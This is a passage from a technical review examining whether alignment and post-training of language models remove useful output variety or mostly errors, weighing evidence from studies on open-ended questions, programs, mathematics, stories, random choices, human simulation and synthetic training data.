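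## Is the variety that alignment removes useful, or mostly errors?

A diversity score can fall because a model stops giving bad answers or because it stops giving good alternatives. The base Llama-3-8B's replies to "Name one reputed job" included part of an English exam, which was useless as an answer, and a list of twenty occupations, which some people might find useful. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to judge the answers that the aligned model no longer gives. They have tried this with open-ended questions, programs, mathematics and stories.

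### Does one long answer contain the lost ideas?

Lake and colleagues believed that most of the lost variety was errors and irrelevance. They tested this on 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is. For each question, they took one answer from the chat version of Llama 2 7B and five from its base version. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat answer covered each base answer, from 1 (the base answer is completely new) to 5 (it is redundant). It also rated how helpful each base answer was.

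Base answers with material that the chat answer lacked were usually unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what the chat answer included. This suggests that alignment had not suppressed many useful ideas. Overlap in word stems showed the same pattern. In one published example, a base sample is a block of JSON, a data format for software, and the chat answer is no worse for leaving it out.

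The weak point is that GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the whole base answer, not just the part missing from the chat answer. If a base model's advice on time management contained one excellent, unusual tip but was otherwise muddled, the whole answer would get a low rating, and leaving the tip out of the chat answer would look like removing an error. Splitting the answers into separate ideas and rating each one would avoid this.

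Other parts of the design also made the study more likely to conclude that little of value disappeared. The base model's bare prompt made digressions likely, and the low temperature made rare answers rarer. An idea with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer has only a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five samples. Lake and colleagues also caution that models with more than 7 billion parameters may behave differently, and that their test can't detect perspectives missing from the base model.

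### Both sides in a single answer

Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 sort five answers from each model to each of 434 contested yes-or-no questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly took one side, while the chat model presented both sides much more often and changed its stance less from sample to sample. Alignment therefore reduced the variety of views across samples (distributional pluralism) but increased the variety within one answer (Overton pluralism).

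Whether it is more useful for a model to vary its answers or to give several views in each answer depends on how people use it. Suppose a base model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Someone who asks once sees only one side, while someone who asks five times has an 83% chance of seeing both. A model that always presents both sides is better for someone who asks once. But a researcher who wants the model to stand in for survey respondents can't recover the 70–30 split from its answers, however many times they ask.

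A two-sided answer isn't always an improvement. The contested questions include whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a balanced answer to that question counts as a gain in pluralism, just like a balanced answer to a real dispute.

The argument also holds only if one answer can include several ideas. A reply about time management can list ten tips, but a metaphor contains one image and a story usually follows one plot. If an aligned model compares time to a river in every sample, the other metaphors never appear. Lake and colleagues excluded most writing tasks, so their results don't extend to these cases.

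### How much variety remains with a better prompt?

If the base model's extra variety consisted almost entirely of errors, a prompt that removed most of the errors should make its answers about as alike as the chat model's. Lake and colleagues' three-example prompt comes close to such a test. These are GPT-4's average ratings, out of 5:

| Model and prompt | Helpfulness, contested | Depth, contested | Helpfulness, open-ended | Depth, open-ended |
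|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, question only | 2.21 | 1.49 | 3.08 | 2.36 |
| Llama 2 base, three examples | 4.00 | 3.18 | 4.34 | 3.46 |
| Llama 2 chat | 4.78 | 4.48 | 4.94 | 4.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.37 | 3.08 | 4.90 | 4.48 |

The examples closed nearly 70% of the helpfulness gap between the base model and the chat model on both sets of questions, but less of the gap in similarity, especially on the contested questions. The prompted base model gave fairly good answers that were still more varied than the chat model's, which suggests that some of the variety lost in alignment was among good answers.

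This evidence is weaker than it looks because the similarity score counts shared words, and the chat answers were about twice as long as the prompted base model's. Some of the remaining variety could also be differences in wording or minor faults. But this comparison is fairer than the one that gave the base model only the question.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's results also suggest that narrower output is not always a trade-off for fuller answers. On the contested questions, its answers shared more words with each other than Llama 2 Chat's did (0.45 against 0.36), but were only a quarter as long. They were also no deeper than the prompted base model's.

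### Counting only programs that run

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* builds a quality test into its diversity score. The researchers removed the goal from 108 competition programming problems, leaving a description of the input, an example input and the name of a function to write, so the model had to decide what the function should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task, or 3,456 for each prompt style. The models were versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including the Tulu models that the Allen Institute for AI trained from them.

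A program was valid if it ran without errors and produced some output on every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if their outputs matched on all the test inputs. With K programs per task, effective semantic diversity is

E = number of different meanings among the valid programs ÷ K

By this measure, post-training increased diversity. The researchers report effect sizes, which divide the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores, and treat anything above 0.8 as large. Relative to base models, the effect size was 1.36 for SFT models, 1.10 for DPO models and 1.54 for models trained with reinforcement learning. Preference-tuned models as a group, including those trained with reinforcement learning, also scored higher than SFT models, with an effect size of 0.77. That advantage came mainly from reinforcement learning, since the difference between DPO and SFT was not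 statistically significant.

The score can rise even if valid programs become more repetitive, because it is the product of two shares:

E = (valid programs ÷ K) × (different meanings ÷ valid programs)

Suppose 12 of an SFT model's 32 programs run and have 11 different meanings, so E is 0.34. After reinforcement learning, 20 of 32 run and have 15 different meanings, so E is 0.47. The ratio of different meanings to valid programs falls from 92% to 75%, but the user gets four more distinct working programs from the same number of attempts.

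Among valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more repetitive output than SFT models (an effect of −1.31, or −3.12 for reinforcement learning alone). Preference tuning therefore produced more distinct working programs by making more programs work, even though the working programs varied less in what they did. This gain assumes a fixed number of attempts. Someone who can discard failures and keep sampling may benefit more from the less repetitive model.

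The results for valid programs suggest the reverse of another of the study's conclusions, that preference tuning reduces variety of form while preserving variety of content. Across all programs, the preference-tuned models used less varied wording and structure than the SFT models. Among valid programs, those differences were small and not statistically significant, but the preference-tuned models' programs were clearly less varied in meaning.

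### An error in the pairwise formula

To compare valid programs only, the researchers needed a score that doesn't fall just because a model has more of them. They averaged a distance d over all pairs of programs:

E(pair) = [2 ÷ (K(K − 1))] × (sum of d over all pairs)

As printed, d is 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid with the same meaning, and 1 otherwise. A valid program and an invalid one therefore count as completely different. An appendix gives another rule, under which d is 0 whenever either output is invalid. The choice makes an enormous difference:

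| 32 programs | Counting meanings | Pairs, as printed | Pairs, appendix rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All valid, all the same | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 valid and all the same, 16 invalid | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 16 valid and all different, 16 invalid | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| All valid, four meanings, eight programs each | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| All valid, all different | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 32 programs in the second row contain one working idea. Of their 496 pairs, 256 combine a valid program with an invalid one, so the printed formula gives 256/496, or 0.52. Replacing the 16 broken programs with working copies of the same idea would lower the score to 0, so failures would raise a score that is meant to exclude them.

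The error probably doesn't affect the programming results. According to the appendix, the researchers counted meanings in most experiments and used pairs only for the valid-only comparisons, which contain no invalid programs, so the faulty rule never applies. But anyone who implements the formula from the main text will get a measure that favours models that produce a mixture of good and bad outputs, as base models tend to do.

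### How much does a valid program have to do?

The validity test is very easy to pass. A function that ignores its input and always returns 7 is valid, and one that always returns 8 counts as a second idea. The measure is objective and easy to compute, and it excludes broken code, but it counts different behaviours even when they are useless, uninteresting or unrelated to the input.

The test may also penalise base models for how they format their output. The researchers had to extract each program from the surrounding text, which they describe as especially difficult for base models. If the software failed to extract a usable function, the base model got no credit for it. Two of the three prompt styles included examples of the expected format, which should have reduced this problem.

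A follow-up experiment used a slightly stricter test, requiring every output to be a list of fewer than 1,000 integers. Preference-tuned models still beat SFT models, with an effect of 1.04. But a list in the right form is only weak evidence that the program that produced it is useful.

### The story scores don't agree

For 100 story prompts, the researchers used an LLM judge to rate quality and diversity. Their statistical summary reports a large advantage in effective diversity for preference-tuned models over both base models (an effect of 1.53) and SFT models (1.54). The separate scores in the appendix look quite different. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the Tulu 3 models trained from it, with no examples in the prompt:

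| Version | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56 | 60 | 18.0 |
| After SFT | 68 | 57 | 22.8 |
| After DPO | 90 | 25 | 17.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 92 | 21 | 16.0 |

SFT improved quality with almost no loss of diversity. DPO improved quality much more but cut diversity by more than half, and the combined score fell back to the base model's level. This case is one of the least favourable to preference tuning, which did better with examples in the prompt. But across all the matched comparisons in the appendix, DPO models beat SFT models in only 6 of 12, and reinforcement learning models beat them in 4 of 9. These scores can't give preference-tuned models a large advantage over SFT models, unless the summary used a different version of the measure.

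The advantage over base models is better supported. Tulu's preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than their base models in 19 of 21 comparisons. But Meta's aligned versions of Llama scored below their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons, and when the prompt contained examples, the judge often rated their stories lower in quality too. An aligned model that writes worse stories than its base version may have had trouble with the prompt, so these results could reflect the prompt format more than the effects of alignment.

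The ranking also depends on how the score combines quality and diversity. For some smaller writing tests, the appendix gives this formula for a pair of texts:

d = judged difference × quality of the first text × quality of the second text

The averages for the 100 story prompts roughly fit the same formula. The formula counts quality twice, so a 35% rise in quality, like the one from SFT to reinforcement learning in the table, raises the score by about 80% if diversity stays the same. If quality counted only once, multiplying the averages would give about 34 for the base model, 39 after SFT, 22 after DPO and 19 after reinforcement learning. The final model would then score far below the base model instead of slightly below it. No single formula can settle how much variety is worth a given loss of quality, because that depends on the use. A publisher who can use only stories of a high standard,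 for example, might want quality to count for much more.

The smaller tests covered creative writing, argumentative writing and brainstorming, with ten prompts each. On all three, post-trained models had higher effective diversity than base models. On brainstorming, preference-tuned models had no significant advantage over SFT models, and the two were nearly equal when the score included a quality threshold. Preference tuning improved quality less on brainstorming than on the other tasks, so the improvement made up for less of the lost variety. Ten prompts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result matters because brainstorming is the task where people most obviously want many different ideas.

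### The loss among correct answers

Mathematics problems and programming tests with a set goal allow a stricter standard, because a program can check whether each answer is correct. Karouzos and colleagues used six such tasks to split Olmo 3's loss of variety into the part that came from removing errors and the part that remains among correct answers. They computed the mean embedding distance over all 16 answers to a prompt, then over only the correct ones. For example, if the distance fell from 0.40 to 0.10 over all answers and from 0.25 to 0.10 over correct ones, the falls would be 0.30 and 0.15. Half of the loss would then remain among correct answers, and the other half would come from removing errors.

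| Task | What counts as correct | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with format rules) | The answer follows the rules | 83% |
| Mathematics | The final answer is right | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | The program passes its tests | 38% |
| HumanEval (programs) | The program passes its tests | Under 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that alignment removes both useful variety and errors, in proportions that depend on the task. This is the best direct evidence that alignment removes more than errors. The percentages need careful interpretation, because "correct" means something different on each task, and a high percentage may matter less when the total loss of variety is small.

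IFEval's 83% probably overstates the loss of good answers. The test checks whether an answer obeys rules about its form, such as a required length, but not whether it is relevant or well written. A base model's digression can pass if it happens to have the right form, so some of the "correct" variety lost on this task may be irrelevant text.

In mathematics, more than half of the lost variety was among correct answers, but those answers varied little to begin with. On school mathematics, the base model's correct answers contained the equivalent of only 1.7 different ideas per problem. Think and Instruct ended with between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the checkable tasks. Someone who wants the right answer has lost almost nothing, and the models have become far more accurate. A teacher who wants to show a class several methods may have lost something, but embedding distance can't confirm this because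 it doesn't show whether two correct solutions use different methods or describe the same method in different words.

On the HumanEval programming test, nearly all of the lost variety came from programs that failed, so alignment mostly removed errors, but on MBPP, the other programming test, more than a third of the loss was among working programs. The encoder used to measure variety was built for ordinary prose, so it may miss differences between programs that a programmer would notice.

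Karouzos and colleagues broke correct programs into nested parts and measured how many parts each pair shared. They report that Think's correct programs are much more alike than those of the base and RL-Zero models, with a distance of 0.53 compared with 0.89. But the first figure comes from HumanEval and the second from MBPP, so the gap could come from the benchmarks rather than the models. A comparison on the same problems would show whether variety among working solutions was lost despite HumanEval's figure of under 10%.

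The split may also compare the models on different problems. Measuring the distance between correct answers requires at least two of them, and a base model produces two correct answers to a hard problem less often than an aligned model does. Unless the researchers used only problems that both models answered correctly at least twice, the base model's average would come from easier problems. Answers to easy problems tend to be more alike, so the base model's correct answers would look less varied than they are, and the comparison would understate the loss of good alternatives.

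### Stories and contested topics

No program can check whether a story is good, so the same split isn't possible for creative writing. The effective number of ideas fell by about 63% in Olmo 3's aligned models, but the LLM judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. An aligned model is therefore the better choice for a reader who wants one story.

The 97% figure comes from comparing one story with another, so it doesn't show that the stories lost to alignment were worthless. A writer looking for an unusual premise might read 16 drafts and keep the best. If each base story independently had a 3% chance of beating an aligned one, at least one of 16 would win 39% of the time. Real samples aren't independent, and the judge might not value what the writer values. It would be more useful to compare the best stories in each set, or the sets as sources of ideas.

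The RL-Zero models' stories were about as varied as the base model's but no better, so keeping the variety wasn't enough to improve them. Those models weren't trained for creative writing, so it's unclear whether such training could have improved the stories without making them less varied.

On contested topics, it is even harder to tell whether the lost variety was useful. The Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects. The embedding distance between its 16 answers would be small if each presented the same range of views, which Lake and colleagues would call a gain in Overton pluralism. It would also be small if every answer took the same side and left out other views.

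By NLI score, contradictions outweighed agreement among Think's answers on PRISM, but not among Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions express different defensible positions or are incoherent.

A model's most frequent answer isn't necessarily the right one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave lower accuracy than taking a single answer for every model, including the base model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the models settling on the misconception that the question was designed to test. In such a case, removing variety would remove some of the correct answers and leave the misconception.

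For contested questions without a correct answer, the stance test would show whether post-training had combined the different views within each answer or dropped some of them. The test involves sorting the 16 answers from each Olmo 3 checkpoint into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

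## On which tasks does a base model's variety pay off?

An aligned model is nearly always the better choice for someone who wants one good answer to one question. A base model's variety can help when a task calls for unpredictable answers, or for answers that vary the way people's do. It can also help when a later step picks out or repairs the good samples, so that the bad ones waste only computing time. But a simpler alternative, such as a random number generator, a better prompt or a filter, might work as well.

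### Random numbers

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 with four aligned models trained from them: Meta's Llama-Instruct, and Tulu 3 after SFT, after DPO, and after full training. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers.

The aligned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. Their most common answer was usually 7, which people also pick too often, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base models also favoured 7, but much less, so alignment probably amplified a bias from pretraining. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, whether base or aligned.

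A higher temperature didn't fix this. For the 8-billion-parameter models, West and Potts raised each aligned model's temperature until its next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. The aligned models' numbers were still less evenly spread than the base model's, because much of the added randomness went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

The results changed when the models wrote ten numbers in one reply. The scores below are chi-squared values, which rise as the counts of the eleven numbers become more uneven:

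| Size | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tulu after SFT | Tulu after DPO | Full Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 13.9 | 115.1 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 |
| 70B | 29.2 | 43.6 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 |

At the larger size, all three Tulu models used the numbers more evenly than the base model, partly because they avoided repeats. A random sequence of this kind usually contains about three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none, yet every aligned model most often produced sequences with no repeats. The base models repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance. In a sequence without repeats, the first nine numbers leave only two candidates for the tenth.

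One line of code does this task better than any of these models, and West and Potts accept that the task has little direct use. An aligned model that can run code doesn't need a base model's help for it.

### Games that punish predictable players

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can guess your next move will beat you. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could see the model's probabilities. Before each round, the program found the model's likeliest move and played the move that beats it. They also tested hide-and-seek, in which the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the likeliest one. These are the net scores (percentage of wins minus percentage of losses) for the 70-billion-parameter models:

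| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The program found the base model 24.5% of the time and Llama-Instruct 69.0% of the time, compared with 14.3% for a random player. In rock-paper-scissors, the aligned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern.

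This opponent is far stronger than a real one, which would have to infer the probabilities from past moves. Against an opponent who moves at random, every player in the table would do as well as a perfectly random player. The base model also lost at rock-paper-scissors, so a random number generator would again do better.

Some games, such as poker, call for random moves with unequal probabilities, which the player must first work out. An aligned model could calculate these probabilities and have a program draw the move, but West and Potts didn't test this. Their results show that aligned models are bad at choosing randomly on their own, which matters mainly when no such program is available.

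### Original poems

No random number generator can write a poem. For a small contest, the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. Each topic had 15 poems, five per model. Crowdworkers compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or their own preference, in separate tasks. The table counts the topics on which each model wrote the winning poem:

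| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Full Tulu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model won all four topics for originality, which would happen only once in 81 contests if the three models were equally original. The result is probably not luck, though there were only four topics and each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average. The published poems also support the result. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep begin with "Softly", and three of its five about coffee begin with "Rich aroma fills the air". The base model's winning coffee poem is about adenosine and neurotransmitters.

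The crowdworkers recognised originality but didn't especially like it. A poem's originality rank barely correlated with its preference rank (−0.08), while its pleasantness rank correlated modestly (0.34). The base model's poems had the worst median preference rank, 10.5 out of 15. They would be more useful to a writer searching many drafts for one strange image than to a reader who wants a nice poem.

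The contest tested only what the models do by default. The prompt asked for a four-line poem on a topic and didn't ask for originality, so a better prompt might have closed some of the gap.

### Standing in for people

Simulated people used in place of human subjects should differ from each other as real people do. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tested whether they do.

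In one task, each person or simulated person named a colour for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and did so twice. The second answer helps to separate two kinds of variety. People might each be unsure and give a new colour every time, or they might have firm associations that differ from person to person. The score for a word is

d = average over people of |I − G| ÷ √2

Here I is the distance between one person's two colours, and G is the typical distance between that person's colours and other people's. If everybody draws from the same range of colours, I and G are about equal and d is near zero. Real people scored 15.82 on average, and every model scored lower at every temperature and with every kind of prompt.

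In the second task, people and language models judged which of two things is more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the answers to estimate the probability that a group holds more than one concept of the same word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Only a few language models reached the human level, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals.

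Alignment reduced diversity on both tasks, but only by about 0.5 on the colour scale, where people score 15.82, and by about 0.08 on the concept scale. Even without this loss, the models would therefore have been less varied than people.

The study also provides very little evidence about base models. In four of its five pairs, the "non-aligned" model had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The only true base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of both analyses.

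Giving each simulated person an age, job and home town in the prompt increased variety less than adding unrelated or scrambled text. Scrambled text isn't a plausible source of human differences, so a prompt can evidently raise the diversity score without making the answers more like those of a human population.

### Base models as mixtures of speakers

Base models do much better at continuing a conversation than at answering a questionnaire. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, explain this by treating a base model as a mixture of possible speakers, just as its answer to a bare prompt mixes the kinds of text the prompt might come from. A few lines of dialogue make some speakers more likely but leave many possible, so the model's replies vary as those speakers' would. On this account, alignment replaces most of the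 mixture with a single assistant's voice.

Kang and colleagues tested seven pairs of base and aligned models on five collections of conversations. They compared the models' messages with real ones using MAUVE, a score that is near 1 when two sets of texts cover the same range in similar proportions. The score falls if a model misses things people write or writes things they don't. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit threads and two collections of people's chats with AI. The aligned models scored substantially lower.

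In a travel-planning task, for example, the simulated user had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating, and the travel assistant opened by asking how they were. The real person and the base model both said they were well and thanked the assistant. The aligned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, aligned models stated three to seven times as many wishes per message as base models or people did.

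The base models' advantage was less consistent for the order of conversational moves, such as requesting something and then giving details. The aligned version of Qwen2.5-14B matched people about as well as its base version, or better. The prompts also differed, since the base models continued a transcript while the aligned models were instructed to simulate the user. A more careful instruction might have helped the aligned models. Some of the conversations may also have been in the base models' training data.

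Base models sometimes went off topic, but a filter dealt with this well. In what Kang and colleagues call a tandem model, the base model writes several candidate messages and an aligned model chooses one without rewriting it. The tandem's MAUVE scores were nearly identical to the base models', and its sequences of moves were the closest to people's. The filter works because the base model's candidates are varied.

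Simulated people may still be unrealistic even when their messages are realistic, because both base and aligned models have knowledge that the simulated person should lack. For instance, it is hard to get a model that can do fractions to simulate a pupil who can't.

### Many attempts with a checker

If a program can check each answer, a user can generate many attempts and keep any that pass. Researchers measure success at this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

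pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose model A solves each of two problems 30% of the time, while model B solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other:

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 51% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 76% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

B scores higher with a single attempt, but A overtakes it at two attempts and scores almost twice as high at ten. A's advantage comes from having some chance of solving each problem. Its correct answers might all use the same method, so a high pass@k doesn't show that a model uses many methods.

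Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same crossover in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained with RLVR directly after pretraining. On six sets of mathematics problems, the RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the harder sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

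They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions the base model could already reach, but adds no fundamentally new ones. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly every problem the RLVR model solved. The base model also gave high probabilities to the RLVR model's solutions, though that test used only two problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on easier problems. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small base model got wrong with its most likely answer but right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning, on top of a much larger improvement in formatting.

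Raising the temperature was again a poor substitute for using the base model. When Yue and colleagues raised an RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They also found that adding a weak KL penalty left first-attempt success about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This supports Karouzos and colleagues' suggestion that dropping the penalty may help preserve variety, although it is one comparison at one penalty weight.

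Training on a stronger model's worked solutions can also help a model solve more problems. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way beat the base model at every number of attempts tested. Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its variety at this stage of training, so a model's answers might become more alike while it learns to solve more problems.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct number by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of a model's attempts are correct. In the example above, model A covers both problems at a τ of 20% and neither at 50%, while model B covers one problem at both levels. Cover@τ suits someone who needs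 reliability, but someone with a perfect checker can use a correct program or proof even if it turns up only once in a thousand attempts.

Guessing explains only part of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had sound solutions for five of the six problems the researchers could judge clearly.

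*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) automated this kind of check, counting an answer only if another model also approved the reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter RLVR model kept its high scores even when its reasoning had to pass several checks. However, it did no better than its base model on Minerva.

Programming tests make lucky guesses very unlikely. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved a 7-billion-parameter model's results on recent programming problems by about 10% at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But that model had already been trained on another model's solutions, so the comparison is with an SFT model, not a base model. Yue and colleagues also started their programming experiments from aligned or distilled models, but their starting models overtook the RLVR models.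 The disagreement suggests the training recipe matters, but we can't infer from either result how a true base model would do on these problems.

Another reply is that the RLVR runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025) makes this case, claiming in its subtitle that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), which cites *ProRL*, claims the opposite in its subtitle, "How Reinforcement Learning Constrains Language Models". The effect of longer training probably depends on which problems the model keeps practising.

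### Training on problems the model already solves

Chen and colleagues, whose work on the self-reinforcing cycle showed pass@256 falling late in training, argue that most RLVR updates go to the wrong problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts. If that matches its true success rate, the model is already almost certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can further concentrate the model's answers.

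To test this, they trained a model only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes could push pass@256 below the base model's, and the decline grew with the success rate.

They also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model solves new problems. Some of these new successes could be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% probability of failing 256 times in a row.

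Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those that the model already solves often. The table compares pass@256 for the base model, ordinary reinforcement learning and BBG:

| Benchmark | Base | Ordinary RLVR | BBG | BBG's first-attempt gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% | 11.1 points |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% | 8.6 points |
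| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% | 12.7 points |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 2.5 points |

The gain on AIME is only three of 30 problems, and on the other benchmarks BBG roughly ties with the base model at 256 attempts. A tie still removes the base model's advantage, because BBG is much better on the first attempt. The experiments used one base model and one training set, so the result may not hold for others.

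*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) is compatible with this result, although it seems to rule it out. It analyses a mathematical model in which different problems share solution strategies, and proves that once the strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem. The base model overtakes the trained one only if these losses reach the hardest problems. A fall from 60% to 50% on an easier problem makes no visible difference over 256 attempts, so the losses can occur there without the base model overtaking.

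The way the attempts are used also matters. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) compared making 16 separate attempts at hard mathematics problems with using some of those attempts to refine a few promising openings. Refinement mostly helped aligned models or made no difference to them, but it did not help base models and often made their results worse. A base model's variety therefore helps mainly when the model makes many separate attempts, which requires a reliable checker and enough computing time.

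### Voting without a checker

Without a checker, a user can sample many answers and take the most common one. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on one problem. A large enough vote will almost always pick the right answer if the wrong answers are spread over six numbers at 10% each, but it will almost always be wrong if they are all the same number.

A checker that recognizes correct answers could solve more problems than majority voting does. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled a small mathematics base model 256 times per problem. A single answer was right 60.6% of the time and the majority answer 72.0%, but 97.2% of problems had at least one correct answer among the samples. In the same experiments, the RLVR model's pass@k curve met the base model's at large k rather than falling clearly below it.

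On school mathematics, Karouzos and colleagues found that voting over 16 answers improved the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24%, the RL-Zero models' by 22% to 26%, and the Think model's by 0.4%. But with a single answer, the base model scored 56% and Think scored 93%, so the base model with 16 votes was still well behind Think with one answer. With a perfect checker, the difference would nearly vanish, since every model solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts.

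Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gains to greater diversity among correct answers. Their best evidence is a comparison of two models that both scored about 49% on algebra. The one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15% from voting, and the other gained 7%. However, correct solutions with different wording count as votes for the same answer, so this kind of diversity can't directly improve the result of voting. The gain depends on how the wrong answers are distributed and how the model's success rate varies across problems. Diversity among correct answers may only correlate with these two factors.

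Variety can also affect which of two aligned models is more useful. On the HumanEval programming test, the Think model solved 87.7% of problems with one attempt, and the Instruct model solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. A programmer with a good test suite can therefore benefit from more attempts without using a base model.

### Drafting training data

Variety matters when one model writes training data for another, because a thousand versions of the same example teach the second model very little. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. A base model sees three examples and writes new ones, then an aligned model corrects and improves each draft while keeping its idea.

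For one test, they generated 1,000 school mathematics problems with the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and used them to train a small aligned model. The trained model then answered 500 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems:

| Source of the training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 21.8% |
| Aligned model alone | 17.8% |
| Base model alone | 22.5% |
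| Aligned model drafts, aligned model refines | 25.4% |
| Base model drafts, aligned model refines | 29.8% |

Zhu and colleagues also give 32.8% for the last arrangement elsewhere in the paper. In the table, most of the improvement over the aligned model alone comes from refinement, which raises accuracy by 7.6 points even without a base model. Using a base model for the drafts adds another 4.4. When GPT-4o did the refining, the base model's drafts raised accuracy by 5 points, from 30.8% to 35.8%. Chance alone could produce a gap of this size on 500 questions, but both comparisons favor the base model's drafts.

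Refinement hardly changed the average similarity between examples, so the variety must come from the drafts. In a test with messages from 20 online discussion groups, the base model's 500 drafts covered 19 of the groups, while the aligned model's covered only 14. On a programming task, however, the base model copied phrases from the three examples, and its drafts were more alike than the aligned model's. Data from the Llama pair also improved results on that task less than data from the aligned model alone, though using GPT-4o as the refiner helped.

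Better prompts gave GPT-4o much of the same variety. When it wrote several examples in a single reply, their average similarity was 0.36 for emails and 0.35 for mathematics problems, compared with 0.35 and 0.31 for the base model. Asking GPT-4o to write as different characters matched the base model on mathematics, but Zhu and colleagues found that the characters changed the problems' surface details more than their content. In the four training tests that compared the methods, drafts from even an 8-billion-parameter base model, refined by GPT-4o, gave better results than any of the prompts used with GPT-4o alone. That comparison doesn't isolate the base model's effect, because only its drafts had a second round of editing.

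## What measurement would show that variety and quality can be separated?

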